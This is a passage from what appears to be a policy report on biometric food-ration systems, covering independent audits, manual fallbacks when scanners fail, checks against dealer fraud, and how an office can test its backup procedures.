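The auditor also has to be free to question who is eligible and to publish the findings. Otherwise an audit can lend credibility to a system like the invented register that picked out opposition households.

### When the system stops

A manual fallback lets people collect food when the scanner, network or database fails. The shop might simply keep a printed list, accept a signature and record why it used the fallback. Andhra Pradesh's smartcard programme is the best available evidence that a fallback and a biometric check can work together, although it paid wages rather than distributing grain.

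The manual fallback lets a dishonest dealer report a failed scan and sign for an absent customer, but removing it would hurt customers whose scans really do fail. The agency could phone or visit a random one in twenty of the people recorded as collecting food without a successful scan, and investigate dealers with unusually many failed scans. It would also need someone at each site with the authority to release food without asking headquarters.

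Paper lists go out of date and can fall into the wrong hands, so an office has to replace them regularly and protect them. It also needs staff who know how to use them. When WFP shut down its Gaza registration platform after the 2026 breach, families who had not yet registered needed another way to sign up. An office can test its backup by turning off the scanner for one morning and counting how many people leave without food.
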